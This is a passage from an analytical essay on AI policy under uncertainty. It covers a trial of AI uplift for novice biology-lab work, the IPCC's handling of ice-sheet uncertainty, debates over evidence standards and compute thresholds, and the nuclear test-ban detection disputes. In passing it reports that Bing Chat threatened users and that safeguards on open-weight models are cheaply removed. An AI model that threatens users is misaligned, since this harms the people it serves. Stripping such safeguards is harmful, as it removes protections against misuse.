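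Most of the team worked for Amazon, which develops AI models and used the findings in its decisions about safeguards and release. Gupta and colleagues recommend setting the thresholds before a study begins, which would make it harder for a developer to explain away an unwelcome result. Even well-prepared graders have to estimate whether an attack would succeed without seeing it attempted, and they may misjudge how hard the practical work is.

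### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of that practical work. Active Site, a non-profit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in summer 2025. The researchers followed the conventions of medical trials. They registered the main outcome in advance, an independent statistician assigned participants at random, and the staff who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.

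The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. A group of 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other 76 could use only the internet, without AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks.

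Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed them, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). Almost everyone had expected higher numbers. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast the result while the trial was under way. The table gives their median forecasts as numbers of participants.

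| | Internet only (of 76) | Internet and AI (of 77) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 14 | 31 |
| All forecasters | 9 | 21 |
| Virologists | 23 | 31 |
| Superforecasters | 6 | 12 |
| Actual result | 5 | 4 |

The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, made the least accurate forecasts, but there were only 17 of them, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. The virologists may have found it hard to imagine how a beginner would struggle with work they do routinely.

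### What nine completions can rule out

The ratio of the two success rates is

(4/77) / (5/76) ≈ 0.79,

which taken alone would suggest that AI made people slightly less likely to finish. Two more completions in the AI group would have raised the ratio to about 1.18 and reversed that impression. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6 per cent, this range corresponds to anything from one to 13 people finishing in the AI group.

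The trial counts strongly against the higher forecasts, at least for novices like these using those models for eight weeks. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of roughly 2 to 13 per cent by a standard calculation, well below the median forecast of 27 per cent.

The study by Hong and colleagues cannot rule out a doubling of the odds of success from a low starting point. They calculated that, with so few completions, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting one. A doubling could matter for security even if most people still failed.

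Other results were more favourable to AI. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 53 people succeeded with AI and 42 without it. The p-value was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, but excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

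Because so few novices completed the tasks, the researchers then combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices would finish a task without AI, the central estimate implies that about 28 would finish with it, with an interval of about 15 to 52. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32.

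The team had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial. An adviser could still truthfully tell a minister either that AI made no significant difference or that it probably helped by about 40 per cent. Both statements describe results from the same 153 people, but the minister might well respond to them differently.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

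Biologists and security scholars often say that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that are hard to write down. On this view, a chatbot can explain a procedure without enabling anyone to carry it out. The trial gives this some support. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that text only describes. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping.

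SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics, disputes how much protection the need for tacit knowledge offers. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, but learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure may take years. They maintain that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, and point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

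Those students, however, had teachers and colleagues to correct them. Participants in the trial had neither, and only nine of the 153 finished the core tasks, even though the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials. Yet 42 of the 76 people without AI grew cells, many more than the researchers had expected. This is consistent with Jia and colleagues' argument that some supposedly tacit skills are fairly easy to learn.

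In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND researchers offered another explanation for the failures. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for a task that required some choices on a computer before any practical work. The original coding suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials and that only 12 of them (21 per cent) then succeeded in the laboratory. The notebooks showed that just 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, which puts the success rate at 41 per cent.

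So lack of practical skill may have been a smaller obstacle than it first appeared, and bad advice from the models may have been a larger one. The original paper also reported that models often gave wrong answers on this task. But the people who got the computer work right may have been more careful in general, in which case the others would have done worse than 41 per cent even with perfect advice.

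Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, and they expect that future trials could find more uplift. That prediction is reasonable, but it again relies on what models write rather than on what people then manage to do. As of October 2026, no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models was publicly known, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as being in the future.

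### What attackers lacked

Threat analysts begin with the people who might attack. They ask what earlier groups lacked and whether AI would have supplied it. The best-known case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had money and scientifically trained members but failed in its attempts at biological attacks in the 1990s. The case shows that knowledge and money were not enough, but analysts cannot rerun it to see whether a chatbot would have helped.

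Much of the other evidence is secret. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that key information about malicious actors and the technical obstacles they face remained confidential to prevent misuse. An intelligence official may therefore have decisive evidence that a university biologist cannot check.

Public cases tend to be ambiguous. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays a report by The Guardian, describes an alleged plot in India in which a doctor and others used chatbots to look for information about the poison ricin. It is unclear whether the answers helped them. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases of researchers who had tried to use its chatbot Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so a chat record may not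 show what the user intended.

Threat analysis can also show that a trial has studied the wrong people. Filippa Lentzos, an expert on science and international security at King's College London, told the newspaper that AI can amplify existing expertise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A trial of novices would miss that effect. Trials of expert teams would be harder to arrange. METR notes that experts are harder to recruit and that success at new research is harder to define.

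An attack requires more than success in a laboratory. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, said in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information from a model is one small step in a long process with technical, operational and motivational barriers. The people who forecast the trial seem to have reasoned similarly. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which AI raised the success rate fivefold, from 5 to 25 per cent. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, then roughly doubled, from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent.

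### How advisers and developers used the results

People's disciplines only loosely match the kinds of evidence they produce. Virologists wrote the exam questions that AI developers use, and a METR researcher helped lead the laboratory trial. Cost is also a poor explanation for the preference for exam questions. METR puts the trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another set of biology questions. Time was a bigger problem, because the trial took four people more than a year to organise and developers released four new frontier models while it was running.

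Advisers' mandates also affected which technology they examined. The US Department of Defense asked for the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), which assessed specialised AI tools for biology, such as programs that predict the structure of proteins. A trial of novices using chatbots would answer few of its questions, which were about what those specialised tools could design. The report found that the tools still had limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a commentary on the report, explains that it favoured conditional responses over blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks.

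People can easily confuse doubts that AI can create new designs with doubts that it can help novices. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Jennifer Doudna, who said in June 2026 that she was not seeing chatbots come up with "a brand-new idea". She may be right, but a novice would not need a new idea to reproduce something already known.

The International AI Safety Report reviewed several kinds of evidence together. Its 2025 edition reported growing evidence that AI was lowering some barriers to biological and chemical weapons, but said the real-world effect was unclear. In October 2025, the report's *First Key Update* said that AI systems might soon help people develop biological weapons, though the evidence was "limited and contested". The 2026 edition came out too early to use the results of the laboratory trial, which were published later that month.

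By then, as the update noted, developers had already put extra safeguards on their most capable models despite incomplete evidence about real-world risks. The trial has since made some forecasters slightly less worried. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR, still thinks companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because safeguards take months to develop. He proposes a laboratory trial about every six months, with faster tests in between. If a trial then found more uplift than expected, a company could tighten the safeguards on a model it controls, but not on copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Guerra's team at RAND found that removing safeguards from open-weight models was cheap and fairly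 trivial, and that these models' capabilities were close to those of frontier models.

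## What do advisers do with risks they cannot yet measure?

When AI developers add safeguards before a laboratory trial has shown a need for them, they are acting on a risk that nobody has measured well. Governments often have to act on such risks too. Climate scientists faced a similar problem in 2007, when they could calculate most of the expected sea-level rise but not the part that might prove largest.

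### The missing ice

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, projected in its fourth assessment (2007) that the sea would be 18 to 59 cm higher by the 2090s than at the end of the twentieth century. Most of the rise would come from seawater expanding as it warmed and from melting mountain glaciers. The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica could add to it by melting at the surface or by sliding faster into the ocean. Some of their glaciers had recently sped up, but the IPCC acknowledged that no models yet existed for key processes that could cause large, rapid changes in ice flow.

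The authors therefore assumed that the extra flow observed between 1993 and 2003 would continue at the same rate, and left any further acceleration out of the range. Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist in the German delegation, explained the effect in RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists. For the scenario with the most warming, the central estimates were

28 (expanding water) + 12 (glaciers) − 3 (surface of the ice sheets) + 3 (ice flow) = 40 cm.

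The surface figure is negative because the authors expected extra snowfall on Antarctica to outweigh melting on Greenland. In this sum, the two ice sheets together add nothing to sea level.

The report also estimated the effect of ice flow increasing in line with temperature, which raised the top of the range by 10 to 20 cm. This estimate was reported separately because its likelihood was unknown. The summary for policymakers said that even larger values could not be excluded.

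Many journalists still reported good news, because the IPCC's 2001 report had gone up to 88 cm. But the 88 cm had included 18 cm for uncertainty about land ice. Without that, and with the same end date (5 cm less) and the same statistical range (3 cm less) as the new report, the older figure becomes

88 − 18 − 5 − 3 = 62 cm,

which is close to 59. Scientists had become less certain about the ice between the two reports, yet the published range had narrowed.

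O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, used interviews and IPCC documents to find out why. The 2001 authors had judged the West Antarctic ice sheet stable for the coming century and had given a very uncertain upper limit for its later collapse. New observations then undermined the judgement that it was stable. A new team of authors, working within a new chapter structure, could not agree on a new one and gave no figure for West Antarctica.

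Another IPCC working group, which assesses the effects of climate change, did publish a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution, with a stated level of confidence. This may be because people who study flooding wanted a number to plan with, whereas physical scientists wanted a model first. But the two groups also had different tasks, so the contrast is only weak evidence that their disciplines explain the difference.

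### Was it right to leave the ice out?

In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement had drawn attention to expected outcomes and away from extreme ones. Michael Oppenheimer had helped write one of the panel's working group reports, so he was not a neutral observer. He and his colleagues pointed out that the panel could have asked experts systematically for their estimates. They also recalled that early models of the ozone layer had left out chemical reactions that most researchers discounted but that turned out to be needed to explain the ozone hole.

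Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the group responsible for the 18 to 59 cm range, replied with Alley and three other colleagues in *A closer look at the IPCC report*, which called several of the criticisms misleading. According to Skeptical Science's summary, they argued that the report had openly said there was no consensus on how much rapid ice loss might add. The critics, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, answered in their *Response* (2008) that people notice a number in a table and often ignore the qualifications in the text. The newspaper coverage supports them.

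The later book *Discerning Experts* (Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues, 2019) compares the ice-sheet case with assessments of acid rain and ozone depletion. *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, an article reposted by Transcend, suggests that scientists try to speak with one voice because they fear people will dismiss a divided report as opinion. But the people O'Reilly and colleagues interviewed never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. They may have been cautious without being asked, a habit that the climate scientist James Hansen (2007) called "scientific reticence".

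Judith Curry, a climate scientist who has often criticised the IPCC for overconfidence, also wanted the full range of plausible outcomes. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), she found no misconduct but thought that leaving out West Antarctica was no use to policymakers. Critics with quite different views of climate policy recommended much the same remedy.

Advisers can also include a new result too early. Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison (2024) discuss an influential study that projected rapid sea-level rise from Antarctica. They warn that planners who act on such findings before other experts have tested them may build the wrong defences and then have to change course. They propose that a diverse group of experts first judge whether the evidence is strong enough to act on.

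Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) asked experts about the ice more systematically in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, giving more weight to those who did well on test questions with known answers. For a world 5°C warmer, the experts' combined median estimate of sea-level rise from the ice sheets was 51 cm by 2100, with a one-in-twenty chance of more than 178 cm.

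The IPCC's 2021 report used that study and presented the two kinds of knowledge separately. It gave a likely rise by 2100 of 28 cm to 1.01 m, depending on emissions. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 m could not be ruled out if emissions were very high, and showed this possibility as a separate line on the main graph. The ice was still a source of uncertainty, but this time readers could see a figure for it. Someone building a beach café could plan for the likely range, while someone building a coastal nuclear power station could use the 2 m line.

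### The same dilemma with AI

The evidence dilemma arises in AI policy because new capabilities appear faster than evidence about a model's effects can be collected. Bengio and colleagues consider it most acute where scientific understanding is weakest. They warn against both underestimating capabilities that emerge quickly and overreacting to technical advances that have little practical use.

Like the climate scientists, advisers on AI can leave an unmeasured risk out, describe several possible futures, ask experts for probabilities, or describe the worst outcome without saying how likely it is. For the risks within their scope, Bengio and colleagues used all of these approaches except leaving a risk out. They adopted four scenarios for the future of AI capabilities from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

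| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but make errors and need much help | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster after about 1960 |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants, but are poor at learning new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Complete many professional computer tasks that might take people a month, under high-level direction | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
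| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work and revise their own strategies | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues called all four scenarios plausible but gave no probabilities. Scenarios can help a ministry find policies that would work in more than one future. But a minister who dislikes regulation can plan for the first row and one who fears AI can plan for the last, and both can cite the same report.

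Probabilities are easier to check. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would solve 55 per cent of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by 2027, and 75 per cent by 2030. In September 2026 a model scored 97.6 per cent on the test's hardest level, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The test's owner had corrected many problems in the meantime, so the comparison is not exact, but the experts had clearly expected slower progress. One miss does not make them bad forecasters, but it gives later advisers a reason to adjust that a scenario without probabilities could not have given them.

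Bengio and colleagues mainly described loss of control by its outcome, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. They judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant ones. Researchers can use this description to decide what to test for, but it doesn't give a finance ministry a basis for deciding how much to spend on prevention.

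### How much proof is enough?

The philosopher Heather Douglas has argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements when they decide how much evidence is enough. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) discusses studies of whether the pollutant dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting doubtful cases as tumours makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless chemical, while counting them as healthy makes people more likely to be exposed to a dangerous one. Pathologists cannot tell from the slides alone which mistake would be worse.

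Douglas thought that values should affect how much evidence scientists demand, but should not count as evidence.

Suppose that a precaution costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent a harm of 50. If p is the probability of the harm without the precaution, acting pays on average when

50p > 1, so p > 0.02, or 2 per cent.

An adviser who waits to be 95 per cent sure of a 50-unit loss would refuse to spend 1 unit on preventing it even at a probability of 90 per cent, when the expected loss is 45 units. If the precaution always works, it is worth taking once the probability passes 2 per cent. If it works only half the time, that threshold doubles to 4 per cent, and it is higher still if the precaution does damage of its own.

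The calculation also shows when disagreement between experts matters. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study on the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20 per cent and superforecasters 8 per cent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one such acceleration in five would cause the harm of 50. The chance of harm would then be 4 per cent on the experts' figure and 1.6 per cent on the superforecasters'. The threshold for acting is 2 per cent, so only the experts would take the precaution. If the harm were 100, the threshold would fall to 1 per cent and both groups would act despite their disagreement.

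Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, argued in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave the choice of threshold to others. This is a sensible division of labour when scientists have a probability to report. Douglas replies that scientists make similar judgements earlier, when they classify a slide or choose a model. The IPCC could not follow Jeffrey's advice in 2007 because it thought nobody knew enough about the ice to give a probability.

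### Can anyone put a probability on extinction?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody can give a useful probability that AI will cause human extinction. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify such a number. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do with accidents, but there is no such set of events for extinction by AI. The second is to calculate the probability from theory, as astronomers use physics to calculate an asteroid's path, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, but forecasters cannot show that they are good at judging events that are unique or extremely rare.

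Their objection matters more as the possible harm grows. If a disaster would do a million times as much harm as the precaution, a one-in-a-million chance of it would be enough to justify acting. Nobody can tell by introspection whether a risk is one in a million or one in a billion, so a guess could justify almost any precaution.

One reply is that a government has to judge the risk even if it refuses to put a number on it. If it declines a precaution that would be worthwhile at any risk above 2 per cent, it is acting as though the risk were lower than that or the precaution ineffective. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments should choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, such as better protection for computer networks. But this doesn't settle what to do about a precaution that is worthwhile only if the danger is real.

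The ice-sheet study offers another reply, since it produced useful probabilities without a reliable model. Its experts, however, could draw on physics, measurements of moving ice and evidence of past sea levels. Forecasters of AI can also build a record on nearer events, such as test scores, though success there says little about their ability to predict extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore most convincing about expensive, permanent restrictions that rest on a single estimate of extinction risk. Their argument has much less force against cheap measures that a government could reverse. (Surveys that ask AI researchers for such probabilities also get widely scattered answers.)

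### The argument over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford University, and 16 co-authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that governments should hold risks to a high standard of evidence if they pursue "highly committal policy" to address them. They wanted more research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people can already do with existing technology, such as a search engine.

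Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, objected that a high standard of evidence can keep governments from getting the evidence they need. Companies hold much of it and have reasons not to share it. Microsoft, for example, published no report on what had gone wrong after its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can train a model not to insult a group of people, but it may still associate that group with worse things in ways that are hard to detect.

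Casper and colleagues also compared calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies. They quoted a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and noted that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company ties that it did not disclose. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but the tobacco comparison has limits. By 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. Researchers still disagree about whether AI could escape human control, so asking for more evidence of that risk can be reasonable rather than a delaying tactic.

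Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accepted that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they thought it was a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce knowledge.

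They listed 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had nine of them fully in place and Britain had one, its testing institute.

Bommasani and a larger group of co-authors moved closer to this position in 2025. They recommended testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring of harms after release and legal protection for outside researchers. They also acknowledged that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had exploited uncertainty. By then both sides agreed that governments should make rules that generate evidence. Bommasani's group still put more emphasis on asking what AI adds to existing risks, while Casper's group worried more that such questions would delay action.

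A variation on the earlier calculation shows why both sides would want to gather evidence, and when it would be unwise to wait for it. Suppose the probability of the harm is 5 per cent. Acting now costs 1, and doing nothing costs 2.5 on average. A study costing 0.1 would reveal for certain whether the harm is coming, and the government could then take the precaution only if needed. If the harm cannot arrive before the study ends, the expected cost of waiting is

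0.1 + (0.05 × 1) = 0.15,

far less than the cost of acting now. Now let q be the chance that a harm which is coming arrives before the results do. The expected cost becomes

0.1 + 0.05 × [50q + (1 − q)],

which exceeds 1 once q is above about 35 per cent. So the case for waiting depends on how fast the harm might arrive as well as on how likely it is. Real studies seldom give certain answers, which makes waiting less attractive. On the other hand, a precaution that governments could not later undo would be a reason to wait longer.

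Casper and colleagues' 15 measures are only partly "risk-agnostic", their term for measures that governments can adopt without first deciding which dangers are real. Even a rule about paperwork depends on some idea of where the problem lies. Many of the measures apply to frontier developers, so they would produce little evidence about a simple hiring program that rejects disabled applicants.

Differences between disciplines do not explain this dispute well. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor are all computer scientists and were in the writing group of the 2026 Safety Report, for which Narayanan was a senior adviser. They could agree on a summary of the evidence while differing over how much evidence a government should require before it acts.

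## How do technical measurements become tests of policy success?

Governments that agree on how much evidence they want still have to choose what to measure. Officials can then come to treat a good result on that measure as proof that the policy works. In the late 1950s, American and Soviet leaders both said they wanted to stop testing nuclear weapons, and their scientists spent much of the next five years arguing about how to distinguish underground tests from earthquakes.

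### From banning tests to detecting them

Fear of radioactive fallout created the first support for a nuclear test ban. But the United States wanted controls agreed before it signed, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first and suspected that foreign inspectors would spy. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out the controls, and called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, objected that a test ban was a political matter, but accepted the proposal in May 1958.

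*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how the Conference of Experts, which met in Geneva that July and August, turned the ban into a problem of detection. The experts found explosions in the air and the sea fairly easy to detect and underground ones much harder. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every distant seismograph should be upwards. With an earthquake, it should be downwards at some of them. To tell the two apart this way, the experts needed clear signals from many stations. They had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, the Rainier test in Nevada, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons of TNT.

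The number of control posts the network needed depended on the smallest explosion it had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170, which he thought could identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on Penney's compromise. Seismologists could calculate what each network would detect, but whether five kilotons was the right limit depended on what a country could gain from smaller tests.

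The Soviet and American governments also gave their experts different tasks. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat and treated the meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans thought they were there to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

### New data and the "big hole"

In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests, known as Hardtack II. In January 1959 its diplomats told the Soviets that the Geneva system would meet its 90 per cent standard only at about 20 kilotons, not five. The experts had expected 20 to 100 earthquakes a year to be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, now put the number at 700 to 3,000, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

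Physicists at RAND then proposed a way to cheat. If a country exploded a bomb inside a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of cracking or deforming permanently. This would weaken, or "decouple", the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion could look like a one-kiloton one. An American panel on improving detection thought a factor of ten more likely, and acknowledged in the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* that its estimates relied on nuclear data from a very small sample.

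The theory was sound, but building the cavity proved difficult. In 1962 an American project planned a cavity for a decoupled test of just 0.1 kilotons, at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting to build the cavity, even though the work did not need to be secret.

Seismologists and physicists from both sides met again in late 1959. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, used the verbatim records to show how they fitted different lines to much the same data. If M is the seismic magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons, the two formulas were

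M = 3.65 + log Y (American)

M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y (Soviet).

For a one-kiloton explosion, the American formula gave a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula gave 4.2. Because small earthquakes are much more common than slightly larger ones, the Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets estimated 3,000. Much of the gap arose because the Soviets decided to leave out readings from stations between about 1,100 and 2,500 km from the explosion, where the Earth's structure weakens the signal, and the Americans kept them in.

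Barth found that every scientist's position in these disputes matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether to have a ban. Both delegations included seismologists and physicists, so discipline can't explain the split. He found no evidence that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments, or that the Americans had instructions to stress the difficulties. The decoupling theory was a partial exception to the influence of politics. Hans Bethe, who supported a ban, and Albert Latter, who opposed one, defended the theory together, but both were on the American side.

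### Why the treaty left out underground tests

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted the figure a month later, provided that both sides also stopped smaller tests for a time. Neither side knew how much the yield behind that magnitude would vary with the rock. Using a formula that seismologists later derived for the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan,

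4.75 = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, so Y ≈ 2.5 kilotons.

At the Nevada site, the same magnitude corresponded to about ten kilotons, so a nominally equal limit would have allowed the Americans tests four times as large.

The two sides also had to agree how many suspicious events foreign inspectors could visit each year. By early 1963 President John F. Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections in the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev offered two or three. More seismology could not have settled this, because the number needed depended on how much risk of exposure would deter a government from testing, which varies between governments. As a simplified example, suppose that instruments leave 12 events unexplained in a year, that one is a secret test, and that inspectors always recognise a test when they visit the site. Three visits chosen at random would have a 25 per cent chance of finding it, and eight visits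 would have a 67 per cent chance. But if a country needed four secret tests to develop a weapon, and all four were among that year's 12 events, even three visits would have about a 75 per cent chance of exposing it.

Other political causes had little to do with detection. France tested its first bomb in 1960, and the Soviet Union cited French tests and the Berlin crisis when it resumed testing in 1961. American officials also thought about who would be blamed if the talks broke down. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* includes an argument that a breakdown over controls would look far better to the public than one over the link with wider disarmament.

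The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made the United States and the Soviet Union more willing to compromise, but a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests would probably not have won the two-thirds majority it needed in the US Senate. The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It had no inspection system because each side could monitor those places with its own instruments. The American military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that an extensive programme of underground tests continued, and better seismographs would not have removed their wish to keep testing.

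Detection was already better than many advisers had said. Richards and Zavales report that the number of Soviet and Chinese earthquakes that seismologists could not tell from a five-kiloton explosion turned out to be approximately zero. They attribute much of the improvement to measuring waves along the Earth's surface, which are much weaker from explosions than from earthquakes. By the late 1960s, seismologists could use this difference to meet the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. The failed negotiations had helped bring in money for this work. In the early 1960s, the Pentagon raised government spending on seismology more than thirtyfold.

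The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. People who had wanted cleaner air could count it as a success, but not those who had wanted to slow the arms race.

### Counting operations

AI regulators have also looked for something they can count, such as the computation used to train a model. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a legal duty or presumption applies to the model. The two best-known thresholds are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

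In October 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* suggested an initial threshold equal to the computing power used to train leading models such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden issued the same month, set a higher threshold. It required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if they used mainly biological sequence data, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). EU legislators chose 10²⁵ for the AI Act.

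*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) collects estimates that help explain the difference: 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations for Claude 2, 2.2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 5.0 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini 1.5. The European threshold therefore covered some of the leading models of the time, while the American threshold would cover only later ones. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that models at the frontier may already be dangerous and those above it may have abilities that nobody can predict, but a lower threshold may burden developers unnecessarily.

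None of this shows that danger begins at either number, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* calls the American one arbitrary. GPT-4 or Claude 2 was suggested as a starting point, but the two models differ more than fivefold in training compute. Proposals for international agreements vary much more. The four that name a limit on training would prohibit it at thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

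President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the federal notification rule, although California has since adopted the 10²⁶-operation threshold in state law. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", and the resulting duties began to apply in August 2025. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even if it exceeds the threshold. The European Commission can change the threshold without the full Parliament's approval, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes.

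Anyone who knows two facts about a model can estimate its training computation. One is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. The other is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. For each token, a typical model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to learn from the error, which gives a rule of thumb of

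6 × parameters × training tokens.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this is

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The model's training compute is above the European threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations and a little over a third of the way to the American one. Its developer could have stayed below the European threshold by training it on fewer than about 4.2 trillion tokens.

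### What the operation count misses

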